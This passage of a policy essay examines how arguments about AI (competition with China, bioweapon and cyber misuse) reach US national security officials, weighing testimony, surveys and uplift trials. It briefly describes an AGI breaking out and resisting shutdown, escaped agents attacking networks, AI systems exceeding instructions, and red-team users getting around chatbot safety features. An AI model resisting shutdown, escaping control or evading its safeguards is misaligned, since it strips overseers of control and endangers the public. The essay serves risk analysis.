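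Katrina Mulligan, who came to OpenAI from national security and works on its government business, said on the same panel that her conversations with officials had changed. When she joined, about eighteen months earlier, she and her colleagues talked about risk nearly all the time. By July 2025 they were talking much more about what the country would lose if it failed to use AI. They had also built demonstrations for officials, including one on drone development. She still wanted the government to examine frontier models before release and to be slow to rely on them in combat.

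This shows what Chhabra and Mulligan think officials should hear, but it doesn't explain why either of them left government. Their employers benefit when the government buys more AI, so their emphasis on adoption could come from conviction, their jobs or both.

The same caution applies to Sara McNaughton, who worked on AI export controls at the Commerce Department and now advises AI companies at a consulting firm. In her May talk *AI National Security Policy*, McNaughton (2025) warned that losing the AI race to China would mean losing America's military advantage for decades. She asked for clear rules that companies can follow, which her clients would also want, and she acknowledged that industry has its own bias.

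Not everyone who emphasizes China works for an AI company, though. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, now works with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (FDD, 2026), his testimony to a House committee, he tried to correct myths that he said were leading policymakers towards defeat in the AI competition.

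Jason Pruet's papers allow a rough comparison of one person's writing before and after a move to OpenAI. In November 2025, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, argued that AI threatens the assumptions behind American defence and that the current defence programme cannot preserve security by itself. Three months later a Jason Pruet, presumably the same man, was writing for OpenAI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI "enhances or threatens" the main functions of a state. The later wording is more balanced, but the co-authors and the subject had also changed, so it is weak evidence that the new job changed his views.

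### How far to trust these accounts

Pay is a concern outside the companies too. Beall co-founded Gladstone AI, a consultancy that wrote a report on AI risk for the State Department, then left in early 2024 to start a political fund. He told VentureBeat (*Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*) that he planned to raise millions of dollars for it. A person who makes a living from a cause may have joined it out of conviction, but can't easily drop it afterwards. Statements that go against the speaker's interests or politics are therefore more credible. Beall, who placed himself on "the libertarian side of the aisle", said people there would hate to contemplate nationalisation, but that the government should plan for it.

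Hindsight can also distort these accounts. Beall described the Chinese bookshelf seven years after he saw it, when he already knew how important AI had become. Earlier records help to check such accounts. VentureBeat quotes a January 2024 post in which he warned of "an AI 9/11", so he was making the September 11 comparison before his 2025 talk, though he was already running an AI risk company when he wrote the post. Danzig's report is less vulnerable to hindsight because he published it before most of the events that might have coloured his memory.

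Former officials also want to keep the respect of their former colleagues, who would respect some reasons for worrying about AI more than others. After Gladstone published its report, a critic pointed out that one of its authors had once written with interest about the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys everything else to make them. A veteran who had found that thought experiment convincing would have good reason to talk about September 11 instead. Beall seems aware of the problem, since he assured his audience that his scenario did not come from a science-fiction novelist.

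His emphasis also varies with the audience. He told the engineers that the race to superintelligence is between humanity and time, not between nations. A month later he testified to the House, and the newsletter Nimitz Tech summarised him as describing two races with China, one of them to control superintelligence, though it may have changed his wording. On television, in Fox News' *Artificial intelligence agents could go rogue and hack companies*, he spoke of escaped agents attacking corporate networks, perhaps only because that was the news that day. A veteran's statements to several audiences, especially audiences with nothing to gain from a particular answer, are better evidence of what persuaded them than statements to just one.

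The hardest problem is that these accounts don't show how many people heard each argument. Suppose 1,000 officials hear about competition with China and 10 of them take up work on AI risk, while 100 hear about loss of control and 5 do. Twice as many veterans would then name China as their reason, even though the loss-of-control argument persuaded 5% of its listeners and the China argument 1%. These numbers are invented, but officials have heard far more about China than about loss of control, so the real comparison could be distorted in the same way. Correcting for this would require counting the people who heard each argument and stayed in their old jobs.

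## The argument from great-power competition

The argument about China that so many officials have heard comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. China is close behind the United States in AI, or soon could be.
3. The American government therefore has to deal with frontier AI now, without waiting for the technology to settle.

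The conclusion is only that officials should pay attention. People who accept both premises disagree widely about what officials should do next.

### How a lead in AI could decide a war

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest case for the first premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers. He thinks a country that used it for weapons research could make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

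Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country as large a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, and the coalition had no great advantage in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology. He also claims that the country leading in superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they launched, for example by finding submarines with better sensors and sabotaging missiles with tiny drones.

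The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can decide a conventional war, but it can't show that AI would produce such a lead within a few years. That depends on whether factories, test ranges and armed forces could keep up with the automated scientists. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't support the claim about disarming a nuclear rival. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown frictions could slow things down, though he still expects the advantage to be decisive.

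A speaker can argue from a weaker premise. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* presents it only as possible that AI will soon match or exceed people in nearly all the fields that matter to economies and armed forces. That may be enough for defence planners, who already prepare for contingencies.

### Whether China is able, and whether it is trying

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations in November 2024. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, MeriTalk reported. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, reports the commission's view that China was catching up in AI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commissioners calling the two countries "neck and neck".

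That phrase referred to a range of important technologies, and the leader varied by technology. The commission offered much less on AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending an American programme. The report also referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. Such errors don't make the recommendation wrong, but they give an official who notices one reason to check the rest of the report.

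Aschenbrenner supports the second premise differently. He accepts that China was behind in 2024 and had not yet made AGI a national effort, but argues that it could compete if its leaders chose to. It could build more computing capacity. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he estimated that its best AI chips gave between a third and a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's. It could also steal American research methods or a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

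Singer distinguishes capability from intent. Aschenbrenner has evidence of what China could do, but he mostly assumes that it will try. China's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030 and an industry worth a trillion yuan, which looks more like industrial policy than a bid for superintelligence. But a public plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now. A careful speaker would tell officials that China has the means to compete, but that the evidence that it intends a crash programme is much weaker.

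### A rival, a budget and a history

The argument from competition involves an obvious actor, the Chinese government. Its intentions supply the intent term in a threat formula, and many intelligence analysts already study that government for a living.

The government also has budgets and procedures for responding, so an official who accepts the argument can start work without waiting for a new agency. The commission wanted the AGI project to have a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for orders, which obliges suppliers to fill them before others. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the House and Senate armed services committees' drafts of the 2026 defence act directed the Pentagon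 to adopt commercial AI and set up teams to oversee the models.

The argument also draws on familiar history. In 2021 the *Final Report* of NSCAI, the national commission on AI, already offered a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". Kuiken invoked the space race and the Apollo programme. Apollo and the Manhattan Project can both be told as stories of American success, but the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test and with help from stolen designs.

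### Mitre's five problems

In March 2025, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, made a broader argument to a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), was drawn from a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones, and then described five problems that AGI could cause. The last column of the table is inferred from his descriptions and is not his own assessment.

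| Problem | Mitre's example | What reaching AGI before China would do |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back | Help, if the advantage is real and lasts |
| Systemic shifts | A change in the balance between hiding forces and finding them | Help, if the armed forces also adopt AI well |
| Empowered nonexperts | A "malicious mentor" that explains how to make malware | Little, unless the government also controls access |
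| Artificial entities | An AGI that breaks out, acts by itself and resists shutdown | Nothing, and haste leaves less time for tests |
| Instability | A government that misjudges its rival's progress and strikes first | Possibly make it worse |

Only the first two problems are mainly contests with another state. Even on those, Mitre differs from Aschenbrenner. Mitre thinks that in the history of military innovation, countries that adopted a technology well have had the advantage over those that invented it. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he warned that progress on one problem could worsen another. For example, a crash programme to get a wonder weapon first could alarm a rival into attacking.

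Mitre raised misuse and loss of control with senators at a hearing on military cyber power. In the recorded version of his testimony, he asked for contingency plans both for a loss of control and for China unexpectedly getting ahead. He could raise the two together because he presented AGI as a set of national security problems, some of which involved China.

### Opposite policies from the same premises

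Aschenbrenner wants the United States to "lock down" its AI laboratories before China steals their methods, and to build its computing clusters at home. The commission wanted more money and faster contracts. These proposals can conflict, since background checks and isolated networks slow researchers down. An official's preference depends largely on whether they think theft or delay is the greater threat to the American lead.

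Chip exports divide people in a similar way. One group would deny China advanced chips because computing power sets the pace of AI development. Another would sell China the chips, arguing that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Huawei and help it improve. Both groups say they are protecting American leadership. Aschenbrenner expected the government to tighten security as AI advanced, but Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls contradicted that forecast.

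Some strategists take great-power rivalry seriously but oppose a race to AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that an all-out race endangers the United States if it stems from the belief that the first country to reach AGI gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead, borrowing from measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Others propose that each side deter the other by threatening to sabotage its AI projects.

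The two premises can't settle these disputes because they cover the stakes and the rival, but not how long a lead would last or how dangerous the technology is to the country that has it.

### The Pentagon puts speed first

In a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

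He gives no estimate of either risk and doesn't define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers would take the phrase to mean misalignment. In a management memo it could also mean offices that don't fully agree with one another. But because the passage is about deploying AI, most readers will probably assume the technical meaning.

His orders are meant to put the companies' latest models into use within 30 days of their public release and to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and a new board can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The 30-day limit leaves testers less than a month with each new model, so the shortfalls in testing that worry Shanahan could get worse.

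Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for now measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This is a little unfair, because Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact", but the monthly reports he wants on his seven leading projects are to focus on deployment speed. The department's interest in speed predates him. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts his AI-acceleration strategy as the department's third in four years.

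Although the memorandum is about adopting commercial models rather than building superintelligence, it shows how a department can respond when its leaders completely accept the competition argument. They paid attention to frontier AI, as the argument is meant to make them do, but concluded that caution was the greater danger.

### Critics of the race

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who works at CNAS, objected to the label "arms race" in a 2021 article for the *Texas National Security Review*. In an arms race, rivals raise military spending abnormally fast, and he found that spending on military AI was too small a part of defence budgets to count as one. He also thought the label could do harm, since officials who believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes that there is a race to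 superintelligence and warns that talk of one could help start it.

If Congress funded a Manhattan Project for AGI, Chinese analysts who infer intentions from arsenals, as the agencies Yarhi-Milo studied did, would see hostile intent and recommend a programme of their own. American analysts would then have the evidence the commission lacked in 2024. The United States has overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s, politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and used it to justify a large military build-up, but analysts later established that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the Americans had dozens.

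Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss weapons more than the other critics do. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It goes back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr asked how much risk from a technology the public would accept, and suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should measure the risk and let democratic institutions decide what is acceptable.

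Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Starr did this during a real nuclear arms race. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations now use a supposed race with China to set looser limits for themselves, and have weakened the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case". A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the armed forces install unreliable models that an enemy can manipulate, rushing to beat China could leave them weaker against it. That objection should matter even to officials who care only about military strength.

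The comparison with the Cold War makes that period look more cautious than it was. Starr's limit applied to power stations, while the weapons programme of the same era exposed soldiers and civilians to radioactive fallout. Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risk from AI as speculative, so a speaker who fears loss of control can use their case for testing but not their whole argument.

### Whether officials would listen otherwise

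Advocates who use the competition argument reply that officials would not listen at all if China were left out of the case. There is some support for this. Beall, who now warns about loss of control, may have come to AI through competition with China. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) urges national security leaders to plan for AI crises, and it pairs reducing risk with a promise to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness".

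Competition with China isn't always needed to make people take AI risk seriously. Danzig's case about loss of control didn't rely on it, and respondents to the IST survey clearly had other reasons to worry. But most of those respondents already worked on AI, so their answers don't show what would get the attention of an official who doesn't.

Most of the same group also expect the rivalry to become more dangerous. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how AI would affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 54% said it would increase the risk and 7% said it would reduce it. Another 27% were uncertain, and most of the 12% who chose "other" said the effect depended on how the countries used AI or which of them was ahead. In the open comments, some respondents preferred information sharing between government and companies to a Manhattan Project, which they feared would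 deepen the country's reliance on a few firms. Others doubted that the race to build the most advanced models would be decisive, and thought it might matter more whose models other countries' governments and armed forces come to depend on.

Officials who expect escalation may still disagree about policy, since one may want talks with Beijing and another may want a larger lead before the crisis comes. The survey also can't show whether the language of a race changes support for safety measures. To find out, researchers could give comparable groups of officials the same proposal for testing models before deployment, with a sentence about the race with China in only half the copies. If support were lower among officials who read that sentence, advocates would know that the language that got them a hearing also reduced support for the policy.

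### Winning a race to a system nobody controls

Advocates who worry about loss of control often accept that the United States must not lose to China, then add that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University for a military audience, similarly argues for winning the AGI race while averting the existential risks "that remain for any winner".

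Whether this changes a listener's mind depends on how likely they think a loss of control is. Suppose a fast programme gives the United States an 80% chance of finishing first and a careful one gives it 65%. The chance that the United States wins with a system it can control is the chance of finishing first multiplied by the chance of keeping control. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Listener | Fast programme | Careful programme |
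|---|---|---|
| Thinks control is almost certain | 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 78% | 0.65 × 0.99 ≈ 64% |
| Thinks control is doubtful | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% | 0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 49% |

The first listener agrees that an uncontrolled system would not be a victory but still chooses speed. Only the second listener, who was already worried about control, has a reason to slow down. So with this repair to the argument, the speaker still has to show that loss of control is a serious possibility.

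Even a listener who accepts that danger may conclude that the country should race harder. Aschenbrenner addresses this in *Situational Awareness*, warning that a narrow win in a tight race would probably be a "pyrrhic victory". He recommends building a longer lead. He argues that the United States could not risk pausing with a two-month lead, but with a two-year lead it could stop for six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing power to alignment research. He dismisses an early safety treaty with China as fanciful.

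The arithmetic of that plan is sound, but officials who had spent years treating every delay as helping China would have to order one themselves, just as the technology became most valuable and a delay was hardest to accept. China might also speed up in response and shorten the lead. Anyone who makes this version of the argument to officials ought to explain how the country would use its lead, including what test results would trigger a pause and who would have the authority to order it.

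## The argument from misuse: weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack

An official who doubts that there is a race with China may still worry about a terrorist with a virus or a criminal gang inside a power company's network. Some terrorists and criminals want to do great harm but lack the skill. According to the argument from misuse, if AI systems give them some of that skill, the danger grows even though nobody's intentions have changed, so governments have a reason to measure and limit that help.

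### A known enemy with a new tool

A person still supplies the intent, so a counter-terrorism analyst can keep an existing assessment of a violent group and revise only the estimate of its capability.

Institutions for handling these threats already exist as well. A global treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans biological weapons, and armed forces and police have had cyber units for years. RAND has a crisis exercise for biological attacks, Viral Uplift, and one for cyberattacks, Cyber Surprise.

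Officials can also see ways to respond. They can deny attackers materials or AI help, detect an attack early, or defend people and networks against it. In an optional section of the IST survey on chemical and biological weapons, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 25 people which single use of AI would do most to reduce the threat. Watching for dangerous pathogens and giving early warning got 36%, while screening orders for synthetic DNA and speeding up medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, got 20% each. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report published that August treats the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable and lists nine ways to reduce it. Planners probably care as much that the risk is manageable as that it could be catastrophic.

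### A classroom exercise reaches heads of government

The argument that AI could help people build biological weapons rests on the fact that some groups want such weapons but don't know how to make them. According to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use a biological agent and failed because it did not understand the bacterium. The worry is that an AI system could have explained it to them.

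The same report compares the costs of attack and defence. A university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000, while a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion. But the first figure is a marginal cost, so it leaves out the laboratory and the trained staff, which a terrorist group lacks.

In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked students to use chatbots to find out how to obtain a virus that could start a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidates and given advice on the next steps. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) write in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that *Science* then covered the exercise, and that a series of reports helped bring the subject to policymakers at the highest levels. Before the November 2023 AI summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned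 that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. At about the same time, President Biden signed an executive order that included a plan to study the danger.

The argument evidently spread quickly, before anyone had good evidence of uplift. The exercise couldn't provide that evidence because it had no comparison group of students who used only a search engine.

### The first experiments

RAND ran a comparison of that kind in the summer of 2023. Mouton and colleagues had teams of three researchers play attackers, a method known as red teaming. The teams worked on four scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two AI models. Three extra teams with different backgrounds also had AI. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

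Four biology experts and four security experts scored every plan from 1 to 9 on whether its biology would work and on whether its operation would work. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when one score is much lower than the other. A plan that scored 9 for its operation and 1 for its biology would get √(9 × 1) = 3 instead of 5.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI. The models sometimes gave troubling answers, but these mostly repeated what was already on the internet. They did not measure how far the models were from being useful, and they recommended watching later models.

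Walsh (2024) thought people were reading too much into this result. With only 15 teams, a modest effect would probably not have reached statistical significance, and the teams were writing plans rather than making anything. He also pointed to a team of experienced chatbot users that RAND added partway through, after others had struggled to get around the models' safety features. That team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

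OpenAI ran a similar study of information-gathering and reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh explains that critics objected to the company's statistical correction, because the result would have been statistically significant without it. So by early 2024 a speaker could cite the same two studies for either conclusion, and a specialist in the audience could dispute both.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

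The best public evidence comes from a trial in which people did the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports on 153 people recruited in the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted, without instruction, five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

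The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. The table compares it with what people had expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual completion of the core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Success at one core task, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

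Everyone had expected AI to at least double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. Nine successes are too few to rule out an effect, however. The results are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected this only about 36% of the time.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. People with AI had the most trouble where the models gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

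The trial covered models from mid-2025, and its researchers warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable result for 2026 models seems to be public. The participants were also given a stocked laboratory, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts of the work. Still, it is the best experiment available, and it is evidence against the claim that AI can turn anyone into a bioweapons maker. A safer claim to make to officials is that AI gave novices little or no help in finishing the work, probably gave them some help in getting started, and has improved since.

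By helping people get started, AI could increase the number of attempted attacks, which success rates don't measure. Suppose ten groups each have a 1% chance of building a weapon, so the expected number of successes is 0.1. If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that number rises to 0.14. If AI also encourages twice as many groups to try, it rises to 0.28. These figures are invented, and paid students are a poor guide to terrorists, but an analyst should ask how many people will attempt an attack as well as how likely each is to succeed.

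### Written instructions and practised hands

The usual objection from biologists concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up by practice and can't easily write down. Lentzos and colleagues argue that handling living organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining them. Organisms change and respond to small differences in treatment, so weapons programmes have needed long periods of trial and error. If this were easy, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. They also warn that exercises for officials often feature the worst case, and that hype rarely helps manage risk. The State Department's arms control bureau sponsored their article, so this objection comes from inside the foreign policy community as well as outside it.

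Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and argue that what makes such projects succeed can be put into words. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a difficult piece of virus work. In their view, safety tests that assume tacit knowledge is a barrier create false confidence.

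Brent and McKelvey's evidence comes from conversations with AI models, whereas Hong and colleagues watched people do lab work. Novices in that study had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested, but they did not complete the core tasks more often than novices without AI. On the other hand, more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task that specialists had expected to be hard without a mentor. So tacit skill does seem to be a barrier, but specialists are not very good at predicting which tasks it makes hard. A determined attacker could also spend years on the work, while the novices had eight weeks.

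RAND published both the 2024 report and Brent and McKelvey's paper, whose title is nearly the opposite of the report's finding. A speaker who cites only one will puzzle an official who has read the other. Hooker, of the AI company Cohere, and co-authors conclude in a review that the research on both chatbots and specialised biological tools is immature and often speculative, and they see no immediate risk from the systems then available. Cohere has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but their criticism of the research is fair.

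### Developers as judges of their own models

AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. In the system card for its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

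The term "well-resourced" shifts the argument away from novices, whom the laboratory trial tested and whom the public debate had mostly been about. A state programme or a wealthy group already has a laboratory and skilled staff, so the objection about tacit skill is weaker for them. The specialists in the IST survey were divided over whether small groups or state programmes were the main danger. A speaker needs to choose which of the two to argue about, because evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other.

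One of the main complaints in the survey, Cybersecurity Dive reports, was that the government has no reliable way to verify developers' claims about their products. Companies may have reasons to exaggerate a model's dangers, because a dangerous model sounds powerful, and reasons to understate them, because crossing a threshold can delay a release. A developer's threshold decision is useful evidence of what it is prepared to state in public, but an independent test would be better evidence of what the model can do.

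### The 70% who did not say "already"

Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the survey's launch event that agreement about biological risk had surprised her. Mauro quotes her as saying that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons development and 33% thought it would within two to three years, although those shares add up to 103%.

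The survey report gives different figures. In it, 33% said AI already increased the risk and 37% said it would within two to three years, a total of 70%. Another 12% thought AI was unlikely ever to increase the risk. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers, of which eight were "already" and nine were "within two to three years".

Hopkins had contrasted the security community with biologists and developers of biological AI models, who in her experience agree much less about the danger. Some of that contrast may still hold after the correction. But eight people's answers are weak evidence that national security professionals think the risk has arrived, and most of the 25 people who chose to answer the section were specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

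Their other answers leaned the same way. In this field, 52% thought AI favoured attackers over defenders, 12% thought it favoured defenders, and 24% saw a rough balance. 64% were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on biology, compared with 41% for chemistry. In the comments, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found broad agreement that AI can design pathogens, but the familiar disagreement about what this implies. One respondent called design "neat and exciting and scary" but much less important than growing, storing and spreading the pathogen. Others thought that barriers to attack were falling faster than defences could improve, partly because governments under-invest in defence.

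### Cyberattacks are easier to demonstrate

Claims about cyberattacks are easier to check than claims about bioweapons. A tester can build a copy of a company's network, have an AI system try to break in, and let officials watch, but no responsible person will make a bioweapon to prove a claim.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated one of its models as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. That spring Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at "Critical", the level above "High". OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and trained or filtered the public version to refuse advanced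 requests.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing the designation. The safeguards may justify the release, but a sceptical official will ask how critical the danger can be if the product goes on sale the same week. A speaker who cites the designation should be ready to explain how the tested model differs from the one customers get.

The survey's lead author, quoted by Mauro, says it opened right after Mythos and Glasswing, so both were in the news when 42 people answered its cybersecurity section. Of these, 92% thought AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities by themselves, and 82% thought agents matched human experts on specific tasks. AI-assisted discovery and use of software flaws was rated a critical risk by 52%, and critical or high by 90%. AI-assisted social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, came next at 35% critical, followed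 by reconnaissance at 25% and new attack techniques at 23%. Only 10% rated AI's analysis of content to automate threats as critical, which surprised one of the survey's authors because models are good at it and attackers already use them for it.

Of the same respondents, 81% said AI was very likely to improve every defensive capability on the list, and 88% expected the gains to be significant or transformational. But 57% thought AI would shift the balance towards attackers in the near term. These answers are consistent if defenders benefit later than attackers do. When ranking the main challenges, 70% put the speed of attacks in their top three, 68% the lower barrier for unskilled attackers, and 57% the volume of attacks.

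Most respondents (93%) also favoured some regulatory standard, with 36% preferring a mixture of federal and sector rules, 31% rules for each sector and 26% mandatory federal requirements for all. Oversight should be in place before AI systems reach these capabilities, according to 85%, although most respondents said that systems had already reached some of them.

The administration's policy has leaned more towards adoption than rules. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the president told the Pentagon in a June 2026 memorandum to bring frontier models to its soldiers and analysts faster. The memorandum covered AI in general and was not necessarily a response to Mythos. At the launch event, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute asked for a trusted-access programme that would give the best defensive tools to poorly funded organisations such as water and rural power companies.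 He also wanted American officials to discuss cyber and biological risks in detail with their Chinese counterparts.

### "So we need to patch faster"

An official can accept the facts about AI hacking and still conclude that nothing fundamental has changed, and several of the survey's respondents came close to this view. One did not expect AI to "break security" but thought it would be very efficient at finding the gaps most organisations already have. According to Cybersecurity Dive's summary of the findings, basic security failures were likely to be the main cause of many AI-related dangers, including loss of control and the theft of model weights and weapons designs.

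They are right about the remedy, and a speaker who denies it will lose the argument to anyone who has run a network. But AI can make that remedy much more urgent. Suppose a water company takes 30 days to install a security update, and attackers usually need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes, so the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. These figures are invented, but the mechanism fits the respondents' concern about speed.

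The burden is also uneven. A large bank can buy AI tools that find and fix its flaws, while a small town's water company may have one overworked administrator. Respondents hoped that AI could relieve such administrators, but feared that it would widen the gap between them and well-funded organisations while making crime cheaper. Rather than asking officials to "take cybersecurity seriously", a speaker would do better to ask them to fund faster updates for particular operators and measure whether the time to install them falls.

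### "So we need it first"

More troublingly, the audience may conclude that its own side should have the capability. An intelligence agency or cyber command will see a use for an AI system that can find flaws in any country's software, so demonstrating the danger to them also gives them a reason to want the system.

The Biological Weapons Convention offers some protection against this by forbidding states to develop biological weapons. But other states can mistake defensive research for weapons research, so a government that studies what AI could help terrorists make may alarm its rivals. No comparable treaty bans cyber weapons, and many states have them.

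After describing AI's growing ability to exploit software flaws, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask how soldiers and poorly funded defenders can get "privileged access to the best tools". In the full survey, 73% of respondents saw cyber defence and network resilience as a leading military opportunity for AI. But 67% supported a ban on autonomous cyber operations, so most of those who saw the opportunity also wanted limits.

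A government that keeps a security flaw secret so that it can use it leaves its own hospitals and power companies exposed to anyone else who finds it. Stronger AI makes it more likely that someone else will find it. A speaker who wants officials to favour defence can make this point purely in terms of the national interest. Officials can accept it without giving up cyber operations, but they would have to consider the harm that could come from the flaws they leave open.

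### From misuse to misalignment

Advocates sometimes present misuse first, hoping that listeners who accept that argument will then take misalignment seriously. Some of what these listeners accept also applies to misalignment, as the table suggests. The table's judgements are inferences from the two arguments, not survey results.

| What the listener accepts about misuse | Bearing on misalignment |
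|---|---|
| AI systems can break into computer networks | Strong: a misaligned system would have the same skill |
| Someone independent should test models before release | Partial: a test of what a model can do may not show what it will do unasked |
| Only vetted people should use the strongest models | Weak: a vetted person's system can still exceed its instructions |
| The danger comes from people who intend harm | Negative: it makes a danger without such people harder to believe |

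The last row describes what makes misuse easy to explain. An official who learns to think of AI as a tool that bad actors could use may conclude that keeping it away from them solves the problem.

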